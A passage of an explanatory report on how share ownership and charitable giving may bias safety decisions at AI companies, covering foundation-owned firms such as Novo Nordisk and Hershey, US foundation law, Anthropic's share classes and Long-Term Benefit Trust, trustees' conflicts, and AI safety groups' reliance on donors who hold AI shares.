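A foundation may have most of its wealth in one company, which could make the foundation cautious or careless depending on who would suffer from a mistake. It has a strong reason to insist on more tests if a faulty drug could bankrupt the company, but a financial reason to avoid paying for them if the harm would fall on strangers who could never sue.

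### Survival, profit and jobs

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on foundation-owned companies. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. Børsting and colleagues, including Thomsen, compared Danish companies' profits and growth between 2000 and 2012. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 listed companies around the world, 97 of them foundation-owned.

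| | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting more than 40 years | 30% | 10% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Share of assets financed by owners rather than lenders | 52% | 42% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Annual sales growth, Denmark | 4.8% | 6.7% | Børsting and colleagues |
| Net profit as a share of assets, Denmark | 1.9% | 3.0% | Børsting and colleagues |
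| Operating profit before depreciation as a share of assets, listed companies | 12.1% | 10.0% | Schröder and Thomsen |

The difference in survival is large but partly misleading. A founder often sets up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early could never become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also made a comparison limited to companies that had reached the age of 30. Among these, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. However, they counted many takeovers as disappearances, and foundations rarely sell. Some of the gap may therefore be due to ordinary owners accepting good offers, not to their companies failing.

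Foundation-owned companies seem to take fewer financial risks. They borrow less, and in Denmark their earnings varied less from year to year. Once Børsting and colleagues adjusted for this lower risk, they found no difference in profitability. Lower risk could therefore explain the Danish companies' lower profits before that adjustment.

The listed companies that Schröder and Thomsen studied were 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more profitable than their peers, after adjusting for size, industry and other factors. The two results need not conflict, since Børsting and colleagues found that large foundation-owned companies did well and small ones did badly. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

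The evidence on workers is weaker. Thomsen and colleagues scored Danish companies on wages, staffing and job cuts, and found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and the rest. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, but the estimate was imprecise. Danish foundation-owned companies kept their managers longer than other companies did, but this difference disappeared after a loss, so foundations may be patient with managers mainly while the company is profitable.

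Founders seldom give a failing company to a foundation, so the good results may reflect which companies foundations receive rather than how they run them. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could foresee profits so far ahead. This is a fair point about the founders' luck or foresight, but a company that collapsed under its foundation before 2001 could not appear in their data, so the sample may still over-represent successful companies. Thomsen and colleagues accept that cautious founders may choose foundations, in which case the companies' caution would predate foundation ownership.

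The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to pay for this work. *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, a page on the Carlsberg Foundation's website, records a grant of about 1 million Danish kroner to Thomsen in 2020. Børsting and colleagues had similar funders and still reported lower profits and slower growth, which is some evidence that the funding did not determine the results.

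### The chocolate company that a charity could not sell

Milton Hershey, an American chocolate maker, put control of his company in a trust that supports a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Hershey shares made up just over half of the trust's assets, so the school's future depended heavily on one company.

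The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the proposed sale, according to Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). But Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would hurt the local community. He argued in court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, which is very critical of his case. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65.

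Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet* reports that they put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million. The attorney general was supposed to protect the charity, but if these figures are right, his intervention left the school much poorer than it could have been.

Klick and Sitkoff also conclude that society as a whole lost, which is harder to show from share prices. If a buyer had planned to raise profits by closing local factories, the price would have included the buyer's gain but not the town's loss. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that the community would lose its identity if the company left.

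The jump in the share price suggests that investors expected a new owner to get more profit out of Hershey than the trust had. The share price alone cannot show whether the trust was a patient owner that gave up some profit to treat workers and neighbours better, or a careless one that let managers waste money.

Hershey's experience suggests that the OpenAI Foundation may find it hard to sell its shares even when selling is prudent. California's attorney general, like Pennsylvania's, has local jobs to consider. But unlike Hershey's trustees, the foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's board. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, controlled the drug company Wellcome until Glaxo bought the company in 1995.

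### The foundation that replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation had usually left management alone, but in 2025 it reportedly pushed for the chief executive to leave sooner, mainly because it thought the company had responded badly to competition and was not earning enough. Eldar and Ørberg describe this episode in *Response*, a reply to Schröder and Thomsen. A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August to revive Wegovy's sales.

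The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors* reports that the directors wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but that the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Helge Lund, who chaired the board, said the two sides had been unable "to reach a common understanding", according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*.

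On 14 November 2025, Lund and six other directors stepped down at a shareholders' meeting. The meeting elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, as the new chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The foundation held 77% of the votes, enough to decide the election alone. It had named its candidates only 24 days earlier.

Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to be so involved for long, and said he would stay for two to three years, according to BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments.

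Eldar and Ørberg think the foundation acted over the chief executive to protect the profits that pay for its grants, and that social purpose had little to do with it. The later change of board seems to fit the same explanation, although better management could also get useful drugs to more patients. The case shows that a charitable owner can act quickly and forcefully when it is unhappy. It is less reassuring about safety, because a hidden danger in a product may be harder for a foundation to see than disappointing sales.

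In November 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair also became chair of the company, which complicates a common comparison with OpenAI. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported critics' view that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board. The Novo Nordisk foundation and company boards still overlap less than OpenAI's, but a foundation that takes charge of a struggling company becomes partly responsible for the company's results.

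### Why American law distrusts these arrangements

An American private foundation could not normally hold as much of a company as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does. Private foundations are charities that typically get most of their money from one donor or a small group. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 generally limits each one to 20% of a company's voting shares, counting those held by its main donors and managers. A foundation that keeps too many shares for too long can face a tax of up to 200% of the value of the excess.

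Congress worried about donors who claimed a tax deduction for giving shares to a foundation and then used the foundation to keep control of the company. If the company paid hardly any dividends, taxpayers would subsidise the donor's control while charities got very little. The Act therefore also bans self-dealing. A private foundation generally cannot buy from, sell to or lend to its main donors, its managers or their families, even at a fair price.

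The 20% limit has two main exceptions. One, named after the food company Newman's Own, lets a foundation own an entire business if all the profits go to charity and the business is independent of the donor's family. The other covers investments that directly serve the foundation's charitable purpose, such as a stake in a business that employs people who struggle to find work.

| | Can it own over 20% of a company? | Can it do business with its donors or managers? | Must it spend about 5% of its assets a year? |
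|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes, at a fair price | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Generally no | To a limited extent, but it cannot pay or lend to its donors | No |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Yes | No |

The OpenAI Foundation avoids the strictest rules for private foundations because it is legally a public charity, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* If the 20% limit on a private foundation's stake in a company had applied to its 26% stake in October 2025, it would have had to dispose of about $30 billion of shares or risk a tax of up to twice that amount. Selling the shares would have slightly reduced its financial interest in OpenAI's growth. The law still prohibits the foundation from overpaying its insiders.

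Congress extended the 20% limit to donor-advised funds in 2006, but this hardly affects Anthropic's donors. The founders have each pledged an average of about 1.1% of the company, and even a private foundation may keep up to 2% of a business regardless of what its donor owns. A founder could therefore move all the pledged shares into a foundation and leave them there for years. The foundation could meet the payout rule with other money or by selling a few shares at a time.

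None of these rules applies to Anthropic's fund, which is an ordinary company rather than a charity. If Anthropic had instead created a private foundation of the same size, the foundation would have had to spend about $3.5 billion a year at the offer price and could not have bought Claude subscriptions from Anthropic, even at a discount.

The rules are meant mainly to stop donors from getting money or favours back from their charities. A donor who funds a group that reviews her company's safety gets no money back, so the rules do not stop her, even if the group becomes afraid to criticise her. Eldar and Ørberg object that the law also guards too much against donors and too little against outside investors, who may push a company away from its social purpose. They would make it easier for charities to own businesses for income, but would have someone check that a business with a social mission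 serves it.

### Would an AI company behave in the same way?

None of the studies in the table above counted accidents, dangerous products or other harm to the public. The closest measure is companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, found that listed foundation-owned companies had better ESG ratings than similar companies and committed to larger cuts in emissions after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

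The average ESG rating was about 57 for foundation-owned companies and 47 for the others. Eldar and Ørberg reply that the main sample had only 69 companies, that ESG ratings are a crude measure of real impact, and that well-run companies may earn good ratings whoever owns them. They also doubt that selling beer serves public health, even if Carlsberg brews it responsibly. Similarly, an AI company could treat its staff well and use clean electricity while releasing a model that helps criminals.

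A more useful study would compare how quickly foundation-owned drug makers and their competitors withdrew medicines that turned out to be dangerous. Drug makers face a choice much like an AI company's, because withdrawing a medicine reduces their sales and mostly benefits people outside the company. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation ownership was associated with especially strong financial results in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge quality. That finding fits Hansmann's argument about trust, but it doesn't show that the companies deserved their customers' trust.

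AI companies also need far more outside money than a typical foundation-owned company. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits businesses that can pay for much of their own growth. A brewer can survive for 50 years on slow growth that might leave an AI company behind its competitors within months. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies listed on a stock exchange were less profitable and invested less than unlisted ones, and they suggest that pressure from outside shareholders may be the reason. OpenAI would face more of that pressure if it listed its shares.

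According to Copenhagen Business School, Ørberg and Eldar have since argued that OpenAI's new structure increasingly resembles that of a European foundation-owned company, while Anthropic's governance centres more on its mission. If they are right about OpenAI, its foundation may behave more like Novo Nordisk's, which stepped in when profits disappointed. But the terms the attorneys general imposed require OpenAI's directors to set profit aside in safety decisions.

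At Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, one nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a separate trust controls the company. Eldar and Ørberg explain that Patagonia separated profits from control for tax reasons. If an AI company did the same, the people who could halt a release would not have to cut their own grants to do it, although they might still care about the budget of the charity that receives the profits.

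## Which rules inside a company limit the influence of shareholding on safety decisions?

Patagonia separates the right to its profits from the right to vote. Anthropic does something similar within a single company. Trustees who own no shares choose most of the directors, and the founders will keep a majority of the other votes even after they give most of their shares away. These rules determine who has power, but those people may still care about the share price. Companies can address that in other ways, such as by paying safety staff in cash.

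### Who votes on what at Anthropic

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own holdings | One per share, but together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
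| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to Anthropic's prospectus, general matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust and the founders can therefore fill every board seat between them. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 also had more than one class of shares. Special votes for founders are therefore common, but it is unusual for a trust to pick most of the board.

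The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If no majority agrees, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust's Class T share has no end date.

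The trust can have the right to appoint most of the board without its appointees holding a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published shortly before the listing, lists seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. The trust had elected Reed Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (who runs the drug maker Novartis). Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi), and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

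### Who can overrule the trust?

The trustees choose and advise directors but do not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Four days before Anthropic filed the prospectus, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation from the Wall Street Journal, described the trust as able to block important decisions. Both may be right. As loops points out, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so the trust could act through its directors.

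If the trustees believed that a model due out in three weeks was dangerous, they could warn the board and ask the directors they had elected to vote against the release. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, can halt a release itself.

Shareholders have always been able to change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement, one of which requires a supermajority of stockholders but not the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

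That gives the people with the most money at stake the power to override the financially disinterested trust. The founders cannot act alone because they need employees' support, which protects the trust, and many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But at OpenAI in 2023, over 90% of employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Rijo found that anyone who joins a rival loses the Class E shares that carry the employees' vote, so those shares stay with current staff and their allies.

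### Control without the shares

The founders now own about 9% of Anthropic. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% but still have 50.1% of the general votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the group votes. That founder would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price.

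This is attractive for safety because investors who want a faster release cannot vote out a founder who delays it, and she cannot claim that she must keep her shares to keep her votes.

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel point out in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that someone who controls a company but owns little of it bears little of the loss from her bad decisions. They were concerned with harm to investors, such as from an overpaid executive or a vanity project. A founder with such control might also put her status, politics or favourite charities ahead of everyone else's interests, and no ordinary shareholder could stop her. At Anthropic, only the directors whom the trust elects could.

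### Are the trustees financially disinterested?

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". They may not directly hold the company's stock, and when Ben Bernanke joined in 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic". This removes the most obvious private interest. However, all four trustees named in October work for institutions that accept donations:

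- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to make medicines available in poorer countries. He was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, another think tank.
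- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard who also advises the US government on national security.

The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined in January, but he was no longer on the list.

Shah's position is the most delicate, because global health is a favourite cause of the effective altruists among Anthropic's donors. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might also make "large donations to traditional nonprofits". A thousandth of the fund's shares was worth about $70 million at the offer price. If Shah came to think that the directors were letting Anthropic release models too quickly, replacing them could anger potential donors to his charity, and a fall in the share price would leave those donors with less to give. Thompson's test concerns Shah's circumstances rather than his character,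 and nothing in his public record suggests that he has ever reasoned like this.

Fontaine also has to raise money for the organisation he runs, and Coefficient Giving, whose founders invested early in Anthropic, has funded that organisation's work on AI. Bernanke and Stubbs have a milder conflict, if they have one, because Brookings and Harvard have many other donors and neither man is responsible for balancing the budget.

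American law holds government officials to a stricter standard than a ban on owning shares. A federal official generally may not work on a matter that would directly affect the finances of an organisation where she is a director, trustee or employee. If a similar rule applied to the trust, Shah could not take part in a decision about gifts to his own charity. The rule might not stop him from choosing Anthropic's directors, because the effect on the charity would be much less direct.

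Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, was one of the trust's first trustees and stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Anthropic has yet to publish its rules for the Public Benefit Fund, and these could go further by barring gifts to any organisation that employs a trustee. A complete ban might deprive patients of good treatment, so the fund could instead let an independent panel decide on such gifts. Neither rule would cover gifts from founders and employees, who choose their own charities. The simplest safeguard for those gifts would be for trustees' employers to publicly disclose any large gift from someone at Anthropic.

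### Is the trust a real check?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the right incentives when a decision could affect people far beyond the company. The trust limits shareholders' influence most strongly over who sits on the board. Investors cannot remove the directors it appoints, nor can the founders through their ordinary votes. A director who wanted to delay a release would therefore have less reason to fear losing her seat than at most listed companies. The trustees also have reputations to protect, and Bernanke could influence the company without using any formal power, because the financial press would report it if he resigned in protest.

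Critics suspected for years that the trust could do very little. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's terms were secret then and still secret when loops called for their publication in October 2026, but Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus later that month. This resolves the complaint about secrecy, but the complaint about stockholders is still partly valid because founders and employees are also stockholders.

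Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is best known for work on it. Paul Christiano, who is best known for such work, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A trustee can choose a good director without being able to build a language model, but may need technical knowledge to recognise that a director has accepted a weak safety argument.

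Anthropic also has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment, and trustees serve one-year terms. Consultation is reasonable when candidates need to understand the company, but managers would be unlikely to recommend someone who strongly criticizes them.

OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested two delays, but the trust is not publicly known to have done anything equivalent so far. It may have prevented problems quietly, or it may never have disagreed with management on anything expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock market listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. Backing a costly delay while the share price was falling would be much better evidence of the trust's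 independence.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. If a company reveals that the people who approved a model own $50 million of the company's shares, readers can treat the approval with more caution. But those people still own the shares, and disclosure can even make their advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, showed how disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. People guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had looked at it closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $20 if they kept their incentive secret and $24 if they disclosed it. The guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers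 may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount.

Disclosure is more useful when experts can check the underlying evidence than when readers have no other source of information. Anthropic publishes a Public Benefit Report every year, which ends with a commentary by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report only every two years. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could add how many shares the people who sign its safety assessments own, and how many they have pledged to charity.

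Recusal goes further because it removes the conflicted person from the decision. It works well when few people have the conflict. Christiano can leave OpenAI matters to his government colleagues, who presumably hold no position at OpenAI. But nearly all of Anthropic's senior people own shares, so if everyone with a large holding stepped aside, a release decision would fall to outsiders who know much less about the model.

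Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The committee could make the most serious decisions in place of the founders, but it would still rely on employees with shares to run the tests and explain the results. The phrase "financially disinterested" applies to the trustees, not to the directors they choose, and listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. A company that wanted a committee to replace conflicted executives would need to pay its members in cash.

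Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose board candidates, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. This gives a founder with billions of dollars in shares a formal role in finding the people who will supervise her, although it matters less for the seats that the trust fills.

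### Cash pay, divestment and blind trusts

A company could avoid creating the private interest by paying its safety staff in cash, as Carlsmith suggested. The usual argument for equity is that it keeps good people from leaving, since they lose whatever has not vested, but cash can vest in the same way. Instead of $1 million in shares released over four years, a company could promise a safety researcher $1 million in a broad investment fund on the same schedule. She would have as much reason to stay, and a fall in the company's share price would hardly affect her.

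European banking rules offer a partial precedent. They require banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the profits of the business units they oversee, but allow part of that pay to be in shares. An AI company would need a stricter rule to remove its safety staff's financial interest in the share price, and it would have to decide who counts as safety staff. If only a small evaluation team gave up equity, the executives who receive its reports could still be biased by their own shares. Good researchers might also avoid safety jobs if colleagues with shares could earn ten times as much when the price soared.

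Employees who already own shares would have to sell them. This would remove their direct interest in the share price, provided they do not receive more shares the next year. Lockups prevent most sales at Anthropic until spring 2027, and tax makes selling expensive afterwards. An early employee in California could owe roughly a third of her gains. US government officials who must sell an investment to take a job can postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Congress has not extended this relief to employees of AI companies, although their conflicts may matter as much.

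Donating shares avoids the tax on the gain, but the amount a donor's favourite cause receives depends on the share price until the charity sells them. Anthropic could match donations only if the charity sells the shares quickly, at least for staff who work on releases. Charities would then miss any later rise in the share price, which many donors would find hard to accept.

In a blind trust, a manager buys and sells investments without telling their owner. This suits a politician with a varied portfolio, who soon no longer knows what she owns. But a founder who put 240 million Anthropic shares into a blind trust would know exactly what it held until the manager sold them. American ethics rules therefore require an official to keep treating an original holding as her own until the manager reports having sold it or its value has fallen below $1,000.

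Blind trusts would be more practical at Anthropic than at most founder-controlled companies. Founders normally resist them because selling the shares also gives up the votes, but the Class F share would preserve the founders' control. The trust's manager would need permission to sell quickly, though, and sales by seven founders would attract attention. None of these tools changes how much someone cares about colleagues' pledges or the Public Benefit Fund.

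### Timing a gift

People inside a company can also choose when to sell or donate their shares. Suppose an executive learns that a model has failed a serious safety test and expects the share price to fall by 20% when the public finds out. Selling $1 million of shares before then would be insider trading, but if she gives them to charity, she can claim a tax deduction on the full $1 million, although the shares may soon be worth $800,000. At a tax rate of 35%, donating before the news saves her an extra $70,000, which gives her a reason to keep the test result secret until after the gift.

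*Deductio ad Absurdum* (2009), by David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, studied large gifts of stock by chairmen and chief executives of public companies. The gifts often came just before sharp falls in the share price, and this pattern was stronger when executives gave to their own family foundations. Some gifts seemed too well timed even for insiders, and Yermack found evidence that executives had backdated them to days when the share price was high. The foundations often kept the stock for a long time, so the executives could continue to vote it.

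*Insider Giving* (2021), by Burcu Avci, Cindy Schipani, Nejat Seyhun and Andrew Verstein, extended the work to large shareholders, using records going back to 1986. After adjusting for the wider market, share prices rose on average by about 6% in the year before these investors' gifts and fell by about 4% in the year after. The rise could be innocent, because people feel more generous when they have become richer. The fall is harder to explain unless donors had inside information, falsified the date of the gift or were unusually good at judging when shares were overpriced, though an average cannot identify which donors did wrong.

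Weak reporting rules used to make it easier to backdate gifts of shares. Until 2023, an insider could report a gift as late as 45 days after the company's financial year ended, so a gift made in early January could go unreported for more than 13 months. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, now requires directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10% of a company to report gifts within two business days. This makes backdating much harder. Insiders can still time their gifts to their advantage, but anyone can now compare the date of a gift with later news.

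Dario and Daniela Amodei will have to report their gifts this way, but most Anthropic employees will not. A junior engineer who has seen a bad test result could still time a gift of shares around it. Anthropic could prevent much of this by letting staff give only during set periods, after it has published its results and any major safety findings.

Insiders can also commit to a schedule before they learn anything important. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, someone who sets up a trading plan in good faith can sell on the planned dates even if she has since learned inside information. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale. The same kind of plan can cover gifts. A plan fixes the dates in advance, but the seller still has an interest in the share price on those dates. Someone with one large sale planned for 1 June has a particular reason to want no bad news in May. Spreading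 the sales evenly over two years would make the price in any single week matter much less.

### Who can enforce the public benefit duty?

The directors must balance profit against the public interest, but under Delaware law a member of the public who fears a dangerous model cannot sue them for balancing badly. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million was about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

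Even a shareholder who qualified to sue would struggle to win. The law protects directors if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. In 2020, Delaware's legislature also decided that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director balancing profit against the public benefit, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. A court can therefore consider a director with a billion dollars in stock disinterested even though she has a severe conflict by Thompson's standard.

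The duty still helps by allowing directors to choose safety over profit without fearing that shareholders will sue them for neglecting returns, which could matter if a delay cost billions. But it does much more to permit caution than to require it. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety decisions, and two attorneys general can enforce the conditions behind it. No charity controls Anthropic, so those officials have no similar agreement with the company.

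A charity that cared about AI safety could take Anthropic's directors to court if employees gave it enough shares, even if the shares carried no votes. It would have to keep about $2 million of the stock to do so. The average employee's pledge, including the company's match, is about 300,000 shares, more than ten times the number a shareholder needs to sue. However, suing might discourage other Anthropic donors from giving to the charity.

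## How far do AI safety groups depend on money from AI shares?

Many AI safety groups rely on a few donors who invested early in Anthropic, and the company's founders and employees may soon give them far more. Critics say this means nobody should trust these groups to judge Anthropic. Tax filings and public statements confirm many of the financial links, but there is much less evidence that the money has changed what the groups say.

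### Who pays for AI safety work?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises the foundation on grants. The couple gave away more than $600 million in 2025, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Only part of that went to AI safety. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare, and the Associated Press reports that in July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

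In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", as Transformer reports, and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. No reliable breakdown of the field's funding exists, and any percentage would depend on whether it included spending by governments, universities and AI companies' own safety teams. But a safety group that needs several million dollars has few other funders to ask if Coefficient turns it down.

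Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021 and included Moskovitz. Tallinn gives tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly to groups that work on the dangers of AI, and much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tallinn signed it, although a pause could have lowered the value of his Anthropic shares.

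Anthropic's employees could become a larger source of money than any of these donors. Their pledges, including the company's match, were worth about $66 billion at the offer price. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $660 million a year, slightly more than Moskovitz and Tuna gave to all causes in 2025. If the share price halved, that amount would halve too.

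| Donor | Tie to Anthropic | Scale of giving, all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Early investors who moved their stake into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 | Over $600 million in 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the first large funding round | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Anthropic's employees | Own shares | About $66 billion pledged, including the match |
| Anthropic's founders | Own shares and control the company | About $112 billion promised, revocably |

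Thousands of new donors might make safety groups less dependent on any one of them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot, but added, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". Newly rich employees can also get advice from Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. However, donors who work at the same company and follow the same few advisers may all favour the same groups. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also reduce the value of all their gifts at once.

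### How much Anthropic stock does Good Ventures own?

In a post on X on 14 September 2026, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation of Anthropic. He claimed that Good Ventures owned more than $7.7 billion of the company's stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that the stake made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He argued that the groups the foundation funds had too much money at stake to let Anthropic fail.

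The foundation's published tax filings cannot confirm this. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of those filings, runs only to June 2024, when the foundation had total assets of $7.94 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake in 2025. Their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit that received it, which may be Good Ventures or a separate organisation.

An earlier filing for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, does not list Anthropic among the foundation's company shares. The foundation also had $2.3 billion in "other" investments, which could include stakes in private companies, but the couple still had their own Anthropic shares to give away two years later.

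The growth Bass describes is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at roughly $1 trillion in its last private funding round, so a $500 million stake could have grown about 15-fold. His claim that the stock makes up most of the portfolio is less certain. If Good Ventures did receive the shares and its other assets were still worth $7.9 billion, the Anthropic stock would be just under half of the total at a value of $7.7 billion. At the offer price, the same shares would be worth about $10.8 billion, or 58% of the total.

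Even if Bass is right about the size of the stake, he exaggerates the effect of losing it. He wrote that if Anthropic failed, so would many of the organisations that fund METR, which tests AI models. Good Ventures spent $377 million in the year to June 2024. The $7.94 billion it had at the time, before the couple moved their Anthropic shares, would last about 21 years at that rate, or 13 years at $600 million a year. Anthropic's failure would probably prevent the foundation from expanding but would not force it to close.

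A crash across the whole AI industry would do more damage. In June 2023 the foundation held about $193 million of shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, and $68 million in Amazon. Both companies have invested in Anthropic. The foundation also held $135 million in ASML, whose machines make advanced computer chips. Many ordinary pension funds own shares in the same companies, so these holdings are weak evidence of bias towards Anthropic, but they make it harder for the foundation to be financially neutral about AI.

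### Can a charity's shares sway the groups it funds?

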